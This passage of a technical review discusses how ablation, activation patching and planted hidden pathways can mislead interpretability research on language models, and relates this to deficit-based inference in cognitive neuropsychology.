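Suppose a later neuron's own part is 0.1 and its slope is −0.6. It contributes −0.5 in the intact run, 0.1 when the core's signal is removed and 0.7 when the signal is reversed. The neuron counteracts whatever the core contributes, in the intact run as well as the damaged one. An observer who only ablated the core would see the neuron's contribution rise from −0.5 to 0.1 and might conclude that it had started compensating for the damage. The response of a true backup, which switches on after damage, would stay flat at first and rise past some threshold.

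Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Straight lines fitted at three doses also predicted the responses at two doses in between fairly well, though Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that another smooth curve might have done so too. The weights provide better evidence that the opposition exists before any ablation. Components whose input weights more closely matched the core's output tended to have steeper slopes, with correlations between 0.55 and 0.82. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked. This does not necessarily conflict with the 30% that Rushing and Nanda reported, because swapping in the activation from an opposite statement need not shrink the residual stream.

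Their account could also explain some of the noise in earlier results. Zero, mean and resample ablation all correspond to points on the same scale, but those points differ from prompt to prompt, so a component with a fixed slope would seem to compensate by varying amounts. Ahmad and colleagues did not test this on ordinary text, and their main experiments cover only one kind of question, with a one-word answer.

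They extend the argument to the naming task, where seven of the ten heads their method could reach followed a straight line with a negative slope. They conclude that the reported backup is the release of a connection that was already active. This is plausible for heads that push towards the wrong name in the intact model, but less so for the backup name movers, because a negative slope shows only that a head contributes more as the name movers' signal weakens. The backups already had a positive direct effect of 0.57 before ablation, so as a group they were helping a little and then helped more.

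Components also often oppose each other in undamaged models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng et al., 2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream on ordinary text. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had added. This reversal appeared during initial training and was larger when the previous layer had added more. Ablating a layer in such a model would therefore also remove some of the next layer's opposition to it, much as in the network with an eraser. But the pattern was absent from GPT-2, so it cannot explain the backup heads found there, which are the best-known case.

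The evidence suggests that those heads have a spared ability that the naming task normally uses only slightly. Rushing and Nanda report that on more general text, the backup heads sometimes copy names without any ablation. The backups also began to copy names when the researchers fed them the residual stream that the name movers normally receive. On this view, both groups respond to the same signal that a name needs copying, but the name movers mostly come earlier and leave the backups with less copying to do. Similarly, RV's slower process for encoding locations determined his answers once the faster one was impaired.

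The eight backups may not all have the same explanation. In the intact network, Wang and colleagues found that four behaved much like name movers. Two others attended equally to both names and copied both, one mostly copied the wrong name from its first mention, and one seemed to copy the subjects of clauses. The first four were already doing a weaker version of the job. The other four behaved differently on the same sentence after the ablation, so the fact that they then produce "Mary" is poor evidence of what they contribute when the name movers are intact.

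## Interventions that activate unused pathways

The backup heads in GPT-2 small were slightly active before anyone ablated the name movers. Other pathways may be completely inactive on ordinary inputs. If a patch activates one of them, the network may give the answer the researcher predicted, but through a computation it never otherwise performs. Researchers noticed this problem when they began to patch parts of a component instead of the whole.

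### Patching along a direction

Many researchers think that networks store features along directions, meaning weighted combinations of many neurons. For example, a weighted sum of one layer's activations might show whether the subject of a sentence is plural. To patch only that feature, a researcher calculates the weighted sum, or reading, on two inputs and changes the activations just enough to replace one reading with the other:

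patched activations = original activations + (other input's reading − own reading) × direction

The direction is the list of weights, scaled to have length 1. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, finds a direction by adjusting the weights with gradient descent until patching along that direction produces the answers that the researcher's theory predicts.

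*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such a patch can succeed for the wrong reason. Its simplest example is a network that has three hidden units and outputs its input unchanged. Units 1 and 3 copy the input, and unit 2 is always 0. The output is unit 3 plus twice unit 2, so unit 1 has no effect on it.

| Run | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Output |
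|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, with unit 3 patched from input 5 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, patched from input 5 along an equal mix of units 1 and 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

Both patches change the output from 1 to 5, but only unit 3 normally carries the signal. Patching along the mixed direction works because unit 1 differs between the inputs, while unit 2 normally stays constant but can change the output. The patch uses the difference in unit 1 to change unit 2. Makelov and colleagues call a direction like unit 1 causally disconnected and one like unit 2 dormant.

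A transformer's MLP layers have many disconnected directions. In GPT-2 small, each MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least three-quarters of the dimensions of its activity have no effect on later layers.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in the naming task, where the network should choose "Mary" and not the repeated name "John". Heads in the eighth and ninth layers signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and the name movers use this signal. The MLP in the ninth layer lies between these heads and the name movers, but Wang and colleagues had found that it contributed little. Makelov and colleagues patched between prompts that differed only in the order of the names, so a successful patch should make the network choose "John". The table shows how much each patch reduced the logit difference between the names. A reduction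 above 100% means the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

| Patch | Reduction in logit difference | Prompts on which the network chose the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0% |
| Direction that DAS found in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Direction that DAS found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

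Patching the whole MLP slightly improves the network's performance, so the layer does not seem to pass on the signal about name order. But patching along one direction inside the MLP cuts the logit difference by nearly half, and most of that effect disappears when the disconnected part of the direction is removed. The residual-stream direction keeps most of its effect under the same test, as expected if it carries the signal.

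Makelov and colleagues expect this to be common. They argue that such a direction probably exists in every MLP between two components that exchange information through the residual stream, and they consider it implausible that all these layers represent the information. They also show that patching along one direction is roughly equivalent to a simple edit of the layer's weights, so such an edit could change a fact by activating a dormant direction in a layer that does not store it. This would explain why other researchers had found that editing a layer can work whether or not the fact seems to be stored there.

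### Whether to call it an illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that a layer's activity usually varies partly in directions that later weights ignore, so a useful direction with a disconnected part is an ordinary feature of the network's geometry. In their view, if patching along that direction works, the researcher has discovered something about the network's causal structure.

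Wu and colleagues support this by applying the test for an illusion to the three-unit network. The test removes the disconnected part of a direction and checks whether patching still works. Even unit 3, the genuine carrier, has a disconnected part, because raising it by 0.8 while lowering unit 2 by 0.4 leaves the output unchanged. They calculate that without this part, the patch raises the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject the correct explanation.

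However, this result depends on leaving the trimmed direction shorter than length 1. Makelov and colleagues define patching for directions of length 1, and if the trimmed direction is scaled back to that length, the patch gives 5 again. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling would strengthen their objection, but in this example it weakens it. Even with rescaling, the test can't distinguish the two directions in this network, because the misleading mixture of units 1 and 2 also gives 5. The network has only one output, so only one direction affects that output, and trimming and rescaling turns both directions into that one. The test is more informative in GPT-2 small, where each MLP writes 768 numbers.

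Wu and colleagues also object to the evidence from GPT-2. The direction in the MLP made the network choose the other name on only 4.2% of prompts, which they regard as a failure to find anything. They add that a percentage reduction in the logit difference can look large when almost nothing has changed. If a patch lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, for example, the reduction is about 50%. This is a fair warning about the measure but a weak objection to this experiment, because the network's average logit difference was about 3.5. The right name was therefore about 33 times as probable as the wrong one, and a reduction of 46.7% would bring that down to six or seven times. Several components often share a job in this circuit, and Makelov and colleagues point out that three with an effect this size would change the answer.

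The objection to the experiment on facts is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. With so little data, DAS could find a direction that makes the network return the other prompt's answer, and we would have no reason to expect that direction to work for any other fact.

The two groups agree about most of what happens in GPT-2. Wu and colleagues repeated the search and also found that the signal about name order lies in the residual stream after the ninth layer, where patching along a direction gave the predicted answer 70% of the time, compared with 4% in the MLP. They disagree mainly about what a successful patch shows. A patch that works through a dormant route is legitimate evidence that a direction can control the answer, but it is misleading as evidence that the network normally uses that direction. The conference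 version of the original paper, by Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), lists Geiger, who had co-written the reply, as a co-author.

### Patches that leave the natural distribution

Wu and colleagues also write that these interventions, by construction, create only states that some input can produce. The three-unit network is a counterexample. Its inputs produce only states in which units 1 and 3 are equal and unit 2 is 0, and neither patched state in the table meets those conditions, not even the one created by the patch that identifies the right unit.

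Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, studied how often this happens and when it matters. The natural distribution is the range of internal states that a network reaches when it processes ordinary inputs without intervention. Grant and colleagues first prove that patching some neurons and not others can lead outside it. Suppose the natural states of two neurons fill a disc of radius r. One state lies at its right edge, a distance r from the centre along the first neuron's axis, and another lies at the top edge, a distance r along the second neuron's axis. Combining the first neuron's value from the right-hand state with the second neuron's value from the top state puts the patched state at

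distance from the centre = √(r² + r²) = r√2

This is about 41% beyond the edge of the disc, although each value is normal on its own. Grant and colleagues extend the proof to any number of neurons. If the natural states form a convex shape, one without dents or holes, such exchanges always stay inside it only if it is a box with sides parallel to the neurons' axes. In such a box, every normal value of one neuron can occur with every normal value of the others.

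The proof shows only that some patches must leave the natural distribution, so Grant and colleagues tested three common methods in language models: a version of DAS; mean-difference patching, which adds the difference between the average states of two classes to a state from one of them; and the sparse autoencoder, a separate network that describes activity as a small number of features and then reconstructs it from them. With each method, the altered states differed from natural ones by more than natural states differed from one another. Grant and colleagues caution that this does not invalidate the methods or their conclusions.

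### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Some departures from the natural distribution have no effect. In the three-unit network, patching unit 3 leaves unit 1 with a value that no longer matches, but the output ignores unit 1. Similarly, if a later layer responds only to whether a value is positive or negative, replacing a large positive value with a small one could leave the layer's response unchanged, even if the new combination of values never occurs naturally. Grant and colleagues call such divergence harmless, but only for some claims. A shift that doesn't change a layer's output may still mislead someone studying what individual neurons inside the layer do.

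Divergence is pernicious when it activates a hidden pathway and the researcher takes the result as evidence of the normal mechanism. Grant and colleagues give a small example with two classes, A and B, and two natural states in each. Three hidden units add up to a score, and a positive score means A. Adding the difference between the class averages should turn B into A, and it does:

| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
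|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A state | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second A state | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Either B state | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B state plus the difference | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B state plus the difference | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

No natural state activates unit 3, but the network classifies the first patched state as A only because of that unit. Someone who looked only at the classifications would see two successes and conclude that the average difference captures how the network recognises A.

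A patch can also cause problems that appear only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third answer, C, which depends partly on a separate context signal. Without the patch, the signal leads to C only when it reaches 1. With the patch, the network still answers A when the signal is below 0.75, but C when it is above. An experimenter who tested only weak signals would think the patch was safe. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can test every context.

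They propose reducing the risk by changing how DAS learns. The usual training rewards a direction only for producing the predicted answer. Their extra term, the counterfactual latent loss, also penalises a patched state for being far from the average of natural states that have the values it is supposed to have:

total loss = error in the answers + ε × distance from the natural average

The distance term combines squared distance with a measure of whether the two states point the same way, and ε sets its weight. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small ε reduced divergence without lowering the share of predicted answers. In a synthetic task, Grant and colleagues trained only on a version of the distance term, not on the answers. The patched states' distance from the natural distribution fell from 0.032 to 0.007 while accuracy stayed above 99%, and the directions worked better on classes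 left out of training.

But the average of natural states may not be a state the network treats as natural. In the example with classes A and B, the average of the two A states scores exactly 0, so the network does not classify it as A. Grant and colleagues also say that their loss reduces both harmless and pernicious divergence and cannot guarantee that no hidden pathway remains. They had no general way to tell harmless divergence from pernicious divergence.

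*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) describes a library for studying reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The library flags patched states that are far from natural ones, and labels them harmless if the patch has a small effect and pernicious if the effect is large. This rule is questionable because patching a component that really matters also has a large effect.

### Planting pathways to test the detectors

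Testing any such check requires knowing which patches succeed for the wrong reason. To create known cases, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, built hidden pathways into four trained language models: GPT-2 small, Pythia models with 1.4 and 6.9 billion weights, and Qwen2.5-7B. Their preprint covers 928 configurations and 1,405,500 interventions.

The prompts tested subject–verb agreement ("The keys near the cabinet", followed by "are" or "is") and pronouns ("The king from Paris said that", followed by "he" or "she"). Liu and Chen chose a direction in the input to a later MLP, found the highest reading on any of their prompts, and added a unit that switches on only above it:

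unit's activity = max(0, reading − highest natural reading − margin)

The unit is therefore silent on every prompt in the benchmark, and the model's answers stay the same. An intervention can activate it by pushing the reading too high. Each configuration had 24 such units, and there were four kinds of pathway:

- Silent: a new unit pushes directly towards one answer or, in some cases, an unrelated token.
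- Hijacking: the unit drives one existing neuron that strongly affects the answer.
- Distributed: it drives 64 existing neurons.
- In-range: it drives 128 existing neurons but never pushes any of them outside its normal range, so only their combination is unusual.

Liu and Chen ran each intervention with the pathways on and off, and counted it as a wrong-mechanism success if it produced the predicted answer only with the pathways on. Switching the pathways off restores the original model, so this comparison avoids the usual doubt about what an ablation measures.

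They then scored each detector by the probability that it would rank a random wrong-mechanism success as more suspicious than a random genuine one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Distance from the nearest natural state never scored above 0.62. On the pronoun task it scored between 0.21 and 0.46 in every model, so wrong-mechanism successes were often closer to natural states than genuine ones were. A related measure, which compares the patched state with the local shape of the natural states around it, did no better.

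Liu and Chen suggest that a small push can change the answer through a planted pathway, while the normal mechanism often needs a larger one. This depends partly on how strong they made the pathways. In their setup, a push one standard deviation past the threshold changes the logit difference by about 3. Weaker pathways would need larger pushes, which might make them easier to detect. Even so, the result shows that a patched state can look normal and still give the right answer by the wrong route.

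### Clamping later neurons to their normal range

Liu and Chen's own detector, Hidden-Pathway Contribution, examines what happens after the patch. They first record the range of each later MLP neuron on ordinary prompts with the same answer, leaving out the most extreme 0.1% at each end. They then repeat the patched run but hold every later neuron within its range, one layer at a time. If the answer depended on unusual activity, much of its logit difference should disappear:

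contribution = (logit difference after the patch − logit difference with clamping) ÷ typical natural logit difference

Suppose a patch makes the network favour "are" by 4, clamping changes this to −1, and the typical difference is 4. The contribution is (4 − (−1)) ÷ 4, or 1.25, so the unusual activity shifted the preference by more than the whole margin of an ordinary answer. A patched state that differs only in ways later layers ignore would score 0, even if it was far from the natural distribution.

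A variant of the test can also detect unusual combinations. Before clamping, it replaces each layer's activity with the closest match that fits the pattern of 30 similar natural runs. The table gives the range of scores across models and tasks, where 0.5 again means guessing.

| Planted pathway | Distance from nearest natural state | Clamping | Clamping after matching to natural runs |
|---|---|---|---|
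| Silent, hijacking or distributed | 0.21–0.62 | 0.82–1.00 | 0.82–0.99 |
| In-range | 0.20–0.54 | 0.39–0.94 | 0.48–0.90 |

The high scores in the first row partly follow from the test's design. Silent, hijacking and distributed pathways push individual neurons beyond their normal range, and clamping prevents this. For silent pathways, clamping is nearly the same as switching the pathway off, which is how Liu and Chen defined a wrong-mechanism success. They treat these results as a basic check that the test works.

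The in-range pathways are the harder test. Ordinary clamping scored 0.94 on agreement in GPT-2, but only 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models. Matching to natural runs beforehand raised the scores to between 0.73 and 0.85 in both Pythia models and on agreement in Qwen. It did not help much on pronouns, where scores were 0.57 in GPT-2 and 0.48 in Qwen. Liu and Chen regard these pathways as an unsolved problem.

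The results also varied from run to run. When Liu and Chen repeated one GPT-2 configuration on a different graphics processor, the number of wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 of 1,024 to 66 of 853, and some detectors' scores changed by up to 0.21. They therefore rely on averages over many configurations. Self-repair is another complication, because later layers may respond to the clamping itself.

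### Searches that find the planted route

DAS is especially likely to use a hidden pathway because it searches for any direction that gives the predicted answer. Liu and Chen trained it on models that contained silent, hijacking or distributed pathways. On the pronoun task, the planted pathway supplied more than half of the logit difference in 81% to 100% of DAS's successes, depending on the model and pathway. On agreement, it did so in at most 7% of successes in GPT-2, where the normal signal is strong, but in up to 47% in the larger Pythia model and 76% in Qwen. DAS used in-range pathways less often. On pronouns, 6% to 17% of its successes in GPT-2 and the Pythia models depended mostly on them, as did about a quarter in Qwen.

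Directions found in the unmodified models could still activate the planted pathways. Liu and Chen applied these directions with the pathways present, making some changes up to four times as large as usual. In the Pythia models, 39% to 63% of the successes on pronouns depended mostly on the planted pathways. A correct direction can therefore still activate a hidden pathway if the change is too large.

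They also tried to make DAS fail by excluding the direction it had found in the original model and the 32 directions in which the natural states varied most. It still succeeded on 8% to 26% of the pronoun prompts. In GPT-2, all of these successes depended mostly on a planted pathway, and in the other models at least 76% did.

In GPT-2, adding a penalty for unusual activity in later layers made unrestricted DAS rely much less on planted pathways. On pronouns, the share of its successes that relied on them fell from nearly all to under 5%, while its success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%. Unrestricted DAS could therefore find a direction that worked mostly without the planted pathways, but training without the penalty had not led to it. The penalty did not fix restricted DAS, since at least 92% of its remaining successes on pronouns still relied on the planted pathways. Liu and Chen did not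 test the penalty in other models.

### Evidence from unmodified models

The planted pathways don't show how often interventions activate unused pathways in practice, so Liu and Chen ran the clamping test on the original models. They counted a success as suspicious if unusual activity supplied more than a typical natural logit difference. They also included the naming task in three of the models. For standard interventions in GPT-2 and the two Pythia models, no combination of method and task had more than 0.8% suspicious successes, and most had none. Suspicious successes were also almost absent in Qwen.

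Successful interventions were usually not suspicious even when the search could not use the most obvious direction. In the larger Pythia model, DAS could not use the direction it had found before or the one in which natural states varied most. It still succeeded on an average of 24% to 33% of prompts, depending on the task, and none of its 2,232 successes was suspicious. The most likely explanation is that the normal signal extends over more directions than the search excluded. Success under such a restriction therefore does not prove that there is a hidden pathway, which supports Wu and colleagues' view that Makelov and colleagues were too quick to find illusions.

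Qwen's results were different. On agreement, about 30% of successes were suspicious, both with one direction of greatest variation excluded (49 of 154) and with four excluded (47 of 155). On pronouns, the figures were 10 of 71 and 8 of 69, and on the naming task there were none. All these suspicious cases came from patches at the last token in the twenty-first of 28 layers. Full activation patches and mean-difference patches at the same place produced none, and unrestricted DAS produced 2 in 808 successes.

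These patches drove neurons beyond their usual range, much as the hijacking pathways did, but the neurons were ones that are active on ordinary prompts, not silent ones. Liu and Chen call the patches candidates because, with no planted pathway to turn off, they cannot confirm that the model reached its answers by a route it never normally uses. Clamping can also exaggerate how much an answer depends on unusual activity if later layers react to the clamping.

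The reassuring results from GPT-2 and Pythia have a similar limit, because the test rarely detects pathways whose neurons stay within their normal range. In the models with planted pathways, the same threshold flagged 80% to 94% of the wrong-mechanism successes that used silent, hijacking or distributed pathways, but at most 2.6% of those that used in-range ones. The near absence of suspicious cases in GPT-2 and Pythia is therefore good evidence that standard interventions in these models rarely depend on individual neurons behaving abnormally, but almost no evidence about unusual combinations of normally behaving neurons. The test also covers only MLP neurons at the last token, so it would miss a hidden pathway that ran entirely through attention heads. In the two largest models, it checked only every other MLP layer.

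Finally, the ranges came from the same narrow sets of prompts on which Liu and Chen intervened. A neuron that exceeds its range on sentences about keys and cabinets might often reach the same value on other text. Some of the candidates in Qwen could be ordinary processes that these prompts don't activate. The backup heads in GPT-2, for example, sometimes copy names on general text without any ablation.

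## What a pattern of deficits can identify

Relearning, self-repair and hidden pathways all mean that damage can do more than remove a part. Even without them, when a patient's mind is just the normal system with pieces missing, different normal systems could fail in the same ways. If they did, no number of patients would show which system people have.

In *On the Methods of Cognitive Neuropsychology*, Glymour (1994) worked out when a pattern of deficits can identify the normal architecture. Neuropsychologists were arguing over whether double dissociations are better evidence than single ones, which Glymour thought was the wrong question. He asked instead which features of the architecture some method could discover, whatever the truth turned out to be, and which no method could.

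### Architectures as graphs

Glymour draws an architecture as a graph, a set of points joined by arrows. Some points are inputs, such as a printed word, some are outputs, such as speech, and those in between are components that nobody can observe directly. An ability links an input to an output, and a person has it only if every component and arrow on the way is intact. Damage can delete any component or arrow, and the abilities that survive form the patient's profile.

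His main example has two inputs and two outputs. Suppose that the inputs are printed and heard words and the outputs are speech and writing. There are then four abilities: reading aloud, copying, repeating, and writing to dictation. Three of the architectures he compares are:

- Separate links: each ability has its own arrow. Damage can remove any combination of abilities, so there are 2^4 = 16 possible profiles, including the normal one.
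- Hub: both inputs feed one component, which feeds both outputs. Damage can cut off either input or either output, but it cannot remove only reading aloud, because the arrows that reading aloud uses also serve copying and repeating. There are three ways to keep at least one input and three ways to keep at least one output. With the profile in which nothing survives, that makes 3 × 3 + 1 = 10.
- Hub with an extra link: reading aloud needs the hub and also a direct arrow from print to speech. Damage to that arrow removes only reading aloud, which adds an eleventh profile.

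Three more architectures attach the extra link to one of the other abilities.

A researcher can tell these six architectures apart by always choosing the most restrictive one that allows every profile seen so far. If the first patients have lost every use of printed words, or every use of speech, the researcher chooses the hub. A patient who has lost only reading aloud rules out the hub, so the researcher switches to the hub with an extra link. If another patient has lost only writing to dictation, only the architecture with separate links still fits.

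This method eventually reaches the right answer and keeps it, but the researcher generally cannot know when that has happened, because the next patient may have a profile nobody has seen. The guarantee also assumes that every possible deletion will turn up in some patient. Stroke damage follows the blood supply, so some deletions may never occur.

Glymour also leaves out inhibitory arrows, as neuropsychologists' diagrams usually do. He notes that including them would allow an injury to give a patient an ability that healthy people lack. If one component normally suppresses another, deleting the first releases the second. Similarly, corrupting the head in GPT-2 small that pushes towards the wrong name improves the network's answers. Damage can therefore improve performance even if, as subtractivity assumes, it adds no new parts.

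### Two architectures with the same deficits

With pictures as a third input, people can also name what they see in speech or writing. In one architecture, all three inputs feed one shared stage, which feeds speech and writing. In the other, printed and heard words first pass through a word stage, which feeds the shared stage, while pictures go straight to the shared stage.

These are different theories of the mind, because only the second includes a component that handles words and not pictures. But damage can produce the same 22 profiles in both:

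| What the patient has lost | Damage if there is only a shared stage | Damage if a word stage comes before it |
|---|---|---|
| Every task with printed words | Arrow from print | Arrow from print |
| Every task with printed or heard words, but not with pictures | Arrow from print and arrow from hearing | Word stage |
| Every task that requires speech | Arrow to speech | Arrow to speech |
| Everything | Shared stage | Shared stage |

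Glymour describes general ways to turn one architecture into another that allows the same set of deficit profiles. A theorist can route some of the arrows entering a component through a new component placed just before it, or some of the arrows leaving it through a new component placed just after it. The theorist can also replace a component with a network, provided that every input to that network can reach every output. The number of ways to insert extra components between a group of inputs and one output grows exponentially with the size of the group.

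According to *Discovery Problem and Cognitive Neuropsychology*, Jeffrey Bub replied that such pairs are one architecture drawn in more or less detail. A component may always contain smaller ones, so researchers can refuse to count the more detailed version as a rival. This is reasonable if a theorist has only split one stage into two successive steps. But for the two architectures above, it would dismiss the question of whether words have a stage of their own, which is the kind of question neuropsychologists want to answer.

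Bub and Bub had also suggested that researchers could identify the whole graph if each hidden component had an input and output specific to it. Glymour thinks this is probably correct but "extraordinarily optimistic".

Glymour's analysis uses only which profiles occur, and researchers might learn more by also counting how often each one occurs. Losing every task with words but none with pictures takes one injury if there is a word stage, and two if there is not, one to the arrow from print and one to the arrow from hearing. If patients with this profile were common and patients with only one of the two arrows cut were rare, a word stage would be the more likely explanation. But this argument assumes that injuries usually damage the two arrows separately. If both ran through the same patch of brain, one stroke would often cut both.

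### Tasks that share every component

The analysis so far has assumed that damage either deletes a component or leaves it intact. Real damage is often partial, and a weakened component might still manage an easy task while failing at a hard one. This possibility weakens much of the evidence that the six architectures seemed to provide. If reading aloud demands the most from the hub, mild damage to the hub will remove only reading aloud. The loss of reading aloud alone was the evidence for an extra link, but mild hub damage would explain it without one. Glymour concludes that even simple problems like this one appear hopeless unless researchers already know which abilities demand the most from each component.

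Researchers usually rely on a double dissociation to rule out differences in difficulty. But two tasks can dissociate in both directions while using all the same components. In the 2003 commentary *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, Chater imagines one athlete with blisters from throwing the javelin and another with blisters from putting the shot. The first can still put the shot but can hardly throw the javelin, and the second has the opposite problem. If bodies were invisible, an observer might infer that the two events use different parts of the motor system. Both events use nearly all of it, including the same hand, but press hardest on different parts of the hand.

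For example, suppose that throwing the javelin requires one part of the hand to be at least 80% intact and another part at least 30%, and that putting the shot requires the reverse.

| Injury | First part of the hand | Second part of the hand | Javelin | Shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | Normal | Normal |
| Blister on the first part | 50% | 100% | Impaired | Normal |
| Blister on the second part | 100% | 50% | Normal | Impaired |
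| Severe injury to the first part | 10% | 100% | Impaired | Impaired |

The two blisters produce a perfect double dissociation, even though both events require both parts of the hand. A double dissociation therefore supports the conclusion that there are at least two components, but it does not show that either task can be performed without one of them, which is what researchers usually want to know.

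The last row suggests a test. If two tasks share their components, severe damage to either component should impair both tasks, while tasks that rely on separate systems should still dissociate however severe the damage. The test is hard to apply to patients because a larger stroke also tends to reach neighbouring areas. It is much easier in a network, where a researcher can ablate a component completely without touching the ones beside it.

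Chater describes two other ways in which a double dissociation can mislead. Two tasks might share everything except one tiny component each, so damage to those components makes nearly identical systems look separate. Or the tasks might use the same components equally but differ in what can replace them. For example, picking fruit and writing on a blackboard both normally involve standing and using the right hand. A person with an injured right hand can pick fruit with the left but cannot write with it, while a person with injured legs can write sitting down but cannot pick fruit. The backup heads in GPT-2 small could cause the same error if an experimenter compared the naming task with one that had no backups.

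Chater still thinks patients can provide useful evidence. Even a single dissociation can be a powerful constraint if a whole class of models cannot reproduce it. His example is W.B.'s disorder, which some connectionist models have difficulty reproducing. The dissociation is informative because particular models fail to explain it, not because it fits a general rule about double dissociations.

### Evidence for a theory and proof of one

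The psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced the double dissociation in 1955 as what researchers needed for "conclusive proof" that a function was specific to one area. In the 2010 paper *Double Dissociation*, Davies argues that cognitive neuropsychologists, like other scientists, infer the best available explanation and do not depend on such proof, since no scientific theory follows logically from the evidence for it. Davies remarks that critics have written papers with titles such as *What do double dissociations prove?*, but that nobody writes similar papers about reaction times.

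In the 1960s, most psychologists thought that information could enter long-term memory only through short-term memory. This theory could explain patient HM, who could not store memories of new events after brain surgery but could still repeat six digits in order. Perhaps long-term memory needs everything that short-term memory needs plus something else, which HM had lost. But the theory also implied that nobody with poor short-term memory could have normal long-term memory.

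Patient KF had that combination. When he heard two digits he could recall only the first, but he learned pairs of words normally. Tim Shallice, who studied him with Elizabeth Warrington, recalled telling her at first that this was "theoretically impossible". KF's case shifted the evidence toward theories in which information can reach long-term memory without passing through the damaged short-term store, though it did not prove any one of them.

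Davies also explains how to rule out a common alternative, that the two patients have different amounts of damage to a single system. Suppose performance on one task stays near normal until the damage is severe, while performance on another declines steadily. A mildly damaged patient might score 95% on the first task and 80% on the second, and a severely damaged patient 5% and 20%. Each patient does better on a different task, which looks like a double dissociation, but the severely damaged patient does worse than the other on both tasks.

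Shallice's solution is to compare the patients with each other on each task. If one patient is better at the first task and the other is better at the second, different amounts of damage to one system cannot explain the results, so long as more damage never improves performance. M.P. and W.B. appear to fit this pattern. She read nonwords far better than he did, and he read real words far better than she did, although they read different lists.

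Kadlec and van Rooij point to a stronger pattern called a reversed association, in which scores on two tasks rise together across some conditions but move in opposite directions across others. They say Dunn and Kirsner showed that this pattern logically implies at least two processes. But the two parts of the athlete's hand are also two processes, so even this pattern would not establish that the tasks use separate systems.

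Davies accepts that these alternatives exist and mentions Glymour's conclusion. He replies that neuropsychologists need only evidence that can shift support from one theory to another, as KF's case did, not a method guaranteed to discover the right architecture.

This is a good answer to anyone who demands proof, but it does not remove Glymour's problem. If two architectures allow exactly the same deficits, the patterns cannot favor one over the other, so researchers have to rely on something else, such as simplicity or evidence from healthy people. If the architectures differ only in how heavily tasks use shared components, researchers need independent evidence of that use. Glymour makes the same point in his conclusion, and he does not regard cognitive neuropsychology as futile either. The two mainly differ in how often they expect evidence from patients to distinguish between the theories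 that people actually hold.

### Sufficient, necessary and unique components in networks

This problem also arises in language models. Researchers can see every component and connection, but the wiring of a transformer rules out very little. Each layer can affect all the later ones through the residual stream, so a great many sets of components could be the circuit for a particular behaviour.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, analyse a common overstatement of patching results. A researcher patches a set of components, observes that the model's behaviour changes, and describes the set as the mechanism for that behaviour. The experiment compares averages over many prompts:

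average output with the set patched ≠ average output without the patch

This shows that changing the set is sufficient to change the behaviour under the tested conditions. It does not show that the set is necessary, which would mean that the model could not have produced its answer without it:

output on this prompt with the set removed ≠ output the model actually gave

Finding a set of components that produces an effect when altered does not show that the set is unique, because altering another set might have the same effect. Joshi and colleagues give the example of refusals, in which a model declines a harmful request. If replacing the activations in one layer makes a model refuse more often, the researcher has learned that intervening there changes refusals on the tested prompts, but not that this layer contains *the* refusal mechanism or that the intervention will work against new attempts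 to get around the model's safeguards.

An equivalence class is a set of explanations that no available experiment can tell apart. Two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, look and weigh the same until someone brings a magnet near them. Glymour's two architectures belong to the same equivalence class if researchers can observe only which deficits occur. Neural networks allow many more experiments than brains do, so their equivalence classes should be smaller. For example, ablating several components together can reveal a backup that single ablations miss.

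Joshi and colleagues consider necessity harder to show than sufficiency because it concerns what would have happened on one particular prompt. This is less of an obstacle in a network than in a patient, because a researcher can rerun the prompt with the component ablated, although the result depends on the replacement value and on whether later components can respond. Uniqueness is harder still, because it requires evidence about every alternative. Joshi and colleagues recommend using both noising and denoising, but consider this only a step towards showing necessity.

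Joshi and colleagues also compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them. About half of the claims could be read as stronger than the method supports, for example because researchers wrote that a component "encodes" something when they had only patched it. This figure depends on how Joshi and colleagues ranked such verbs, and they accept that some of the wording may be habit in the field. It is evidence that interpretability papers are prone to overstatement, not that half of their findings are wrong.

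### Language models tested like patients

In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) lesioned language models and described their failures with a test based on one for people with aphasia. They used five models with about a billion weights each, from the Llama, Gemma and OLMo families. Each lesion set 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the weights in one matrix of one layer to zero. Four of the seven kinds of matrix belong to the attention heads. The query and key matrices determine how much a head attends to each token, and the value and output matrices determine what information it passes on. The other three kinds belong to the MLP, which Roll and colleagues call the feed-forward network.

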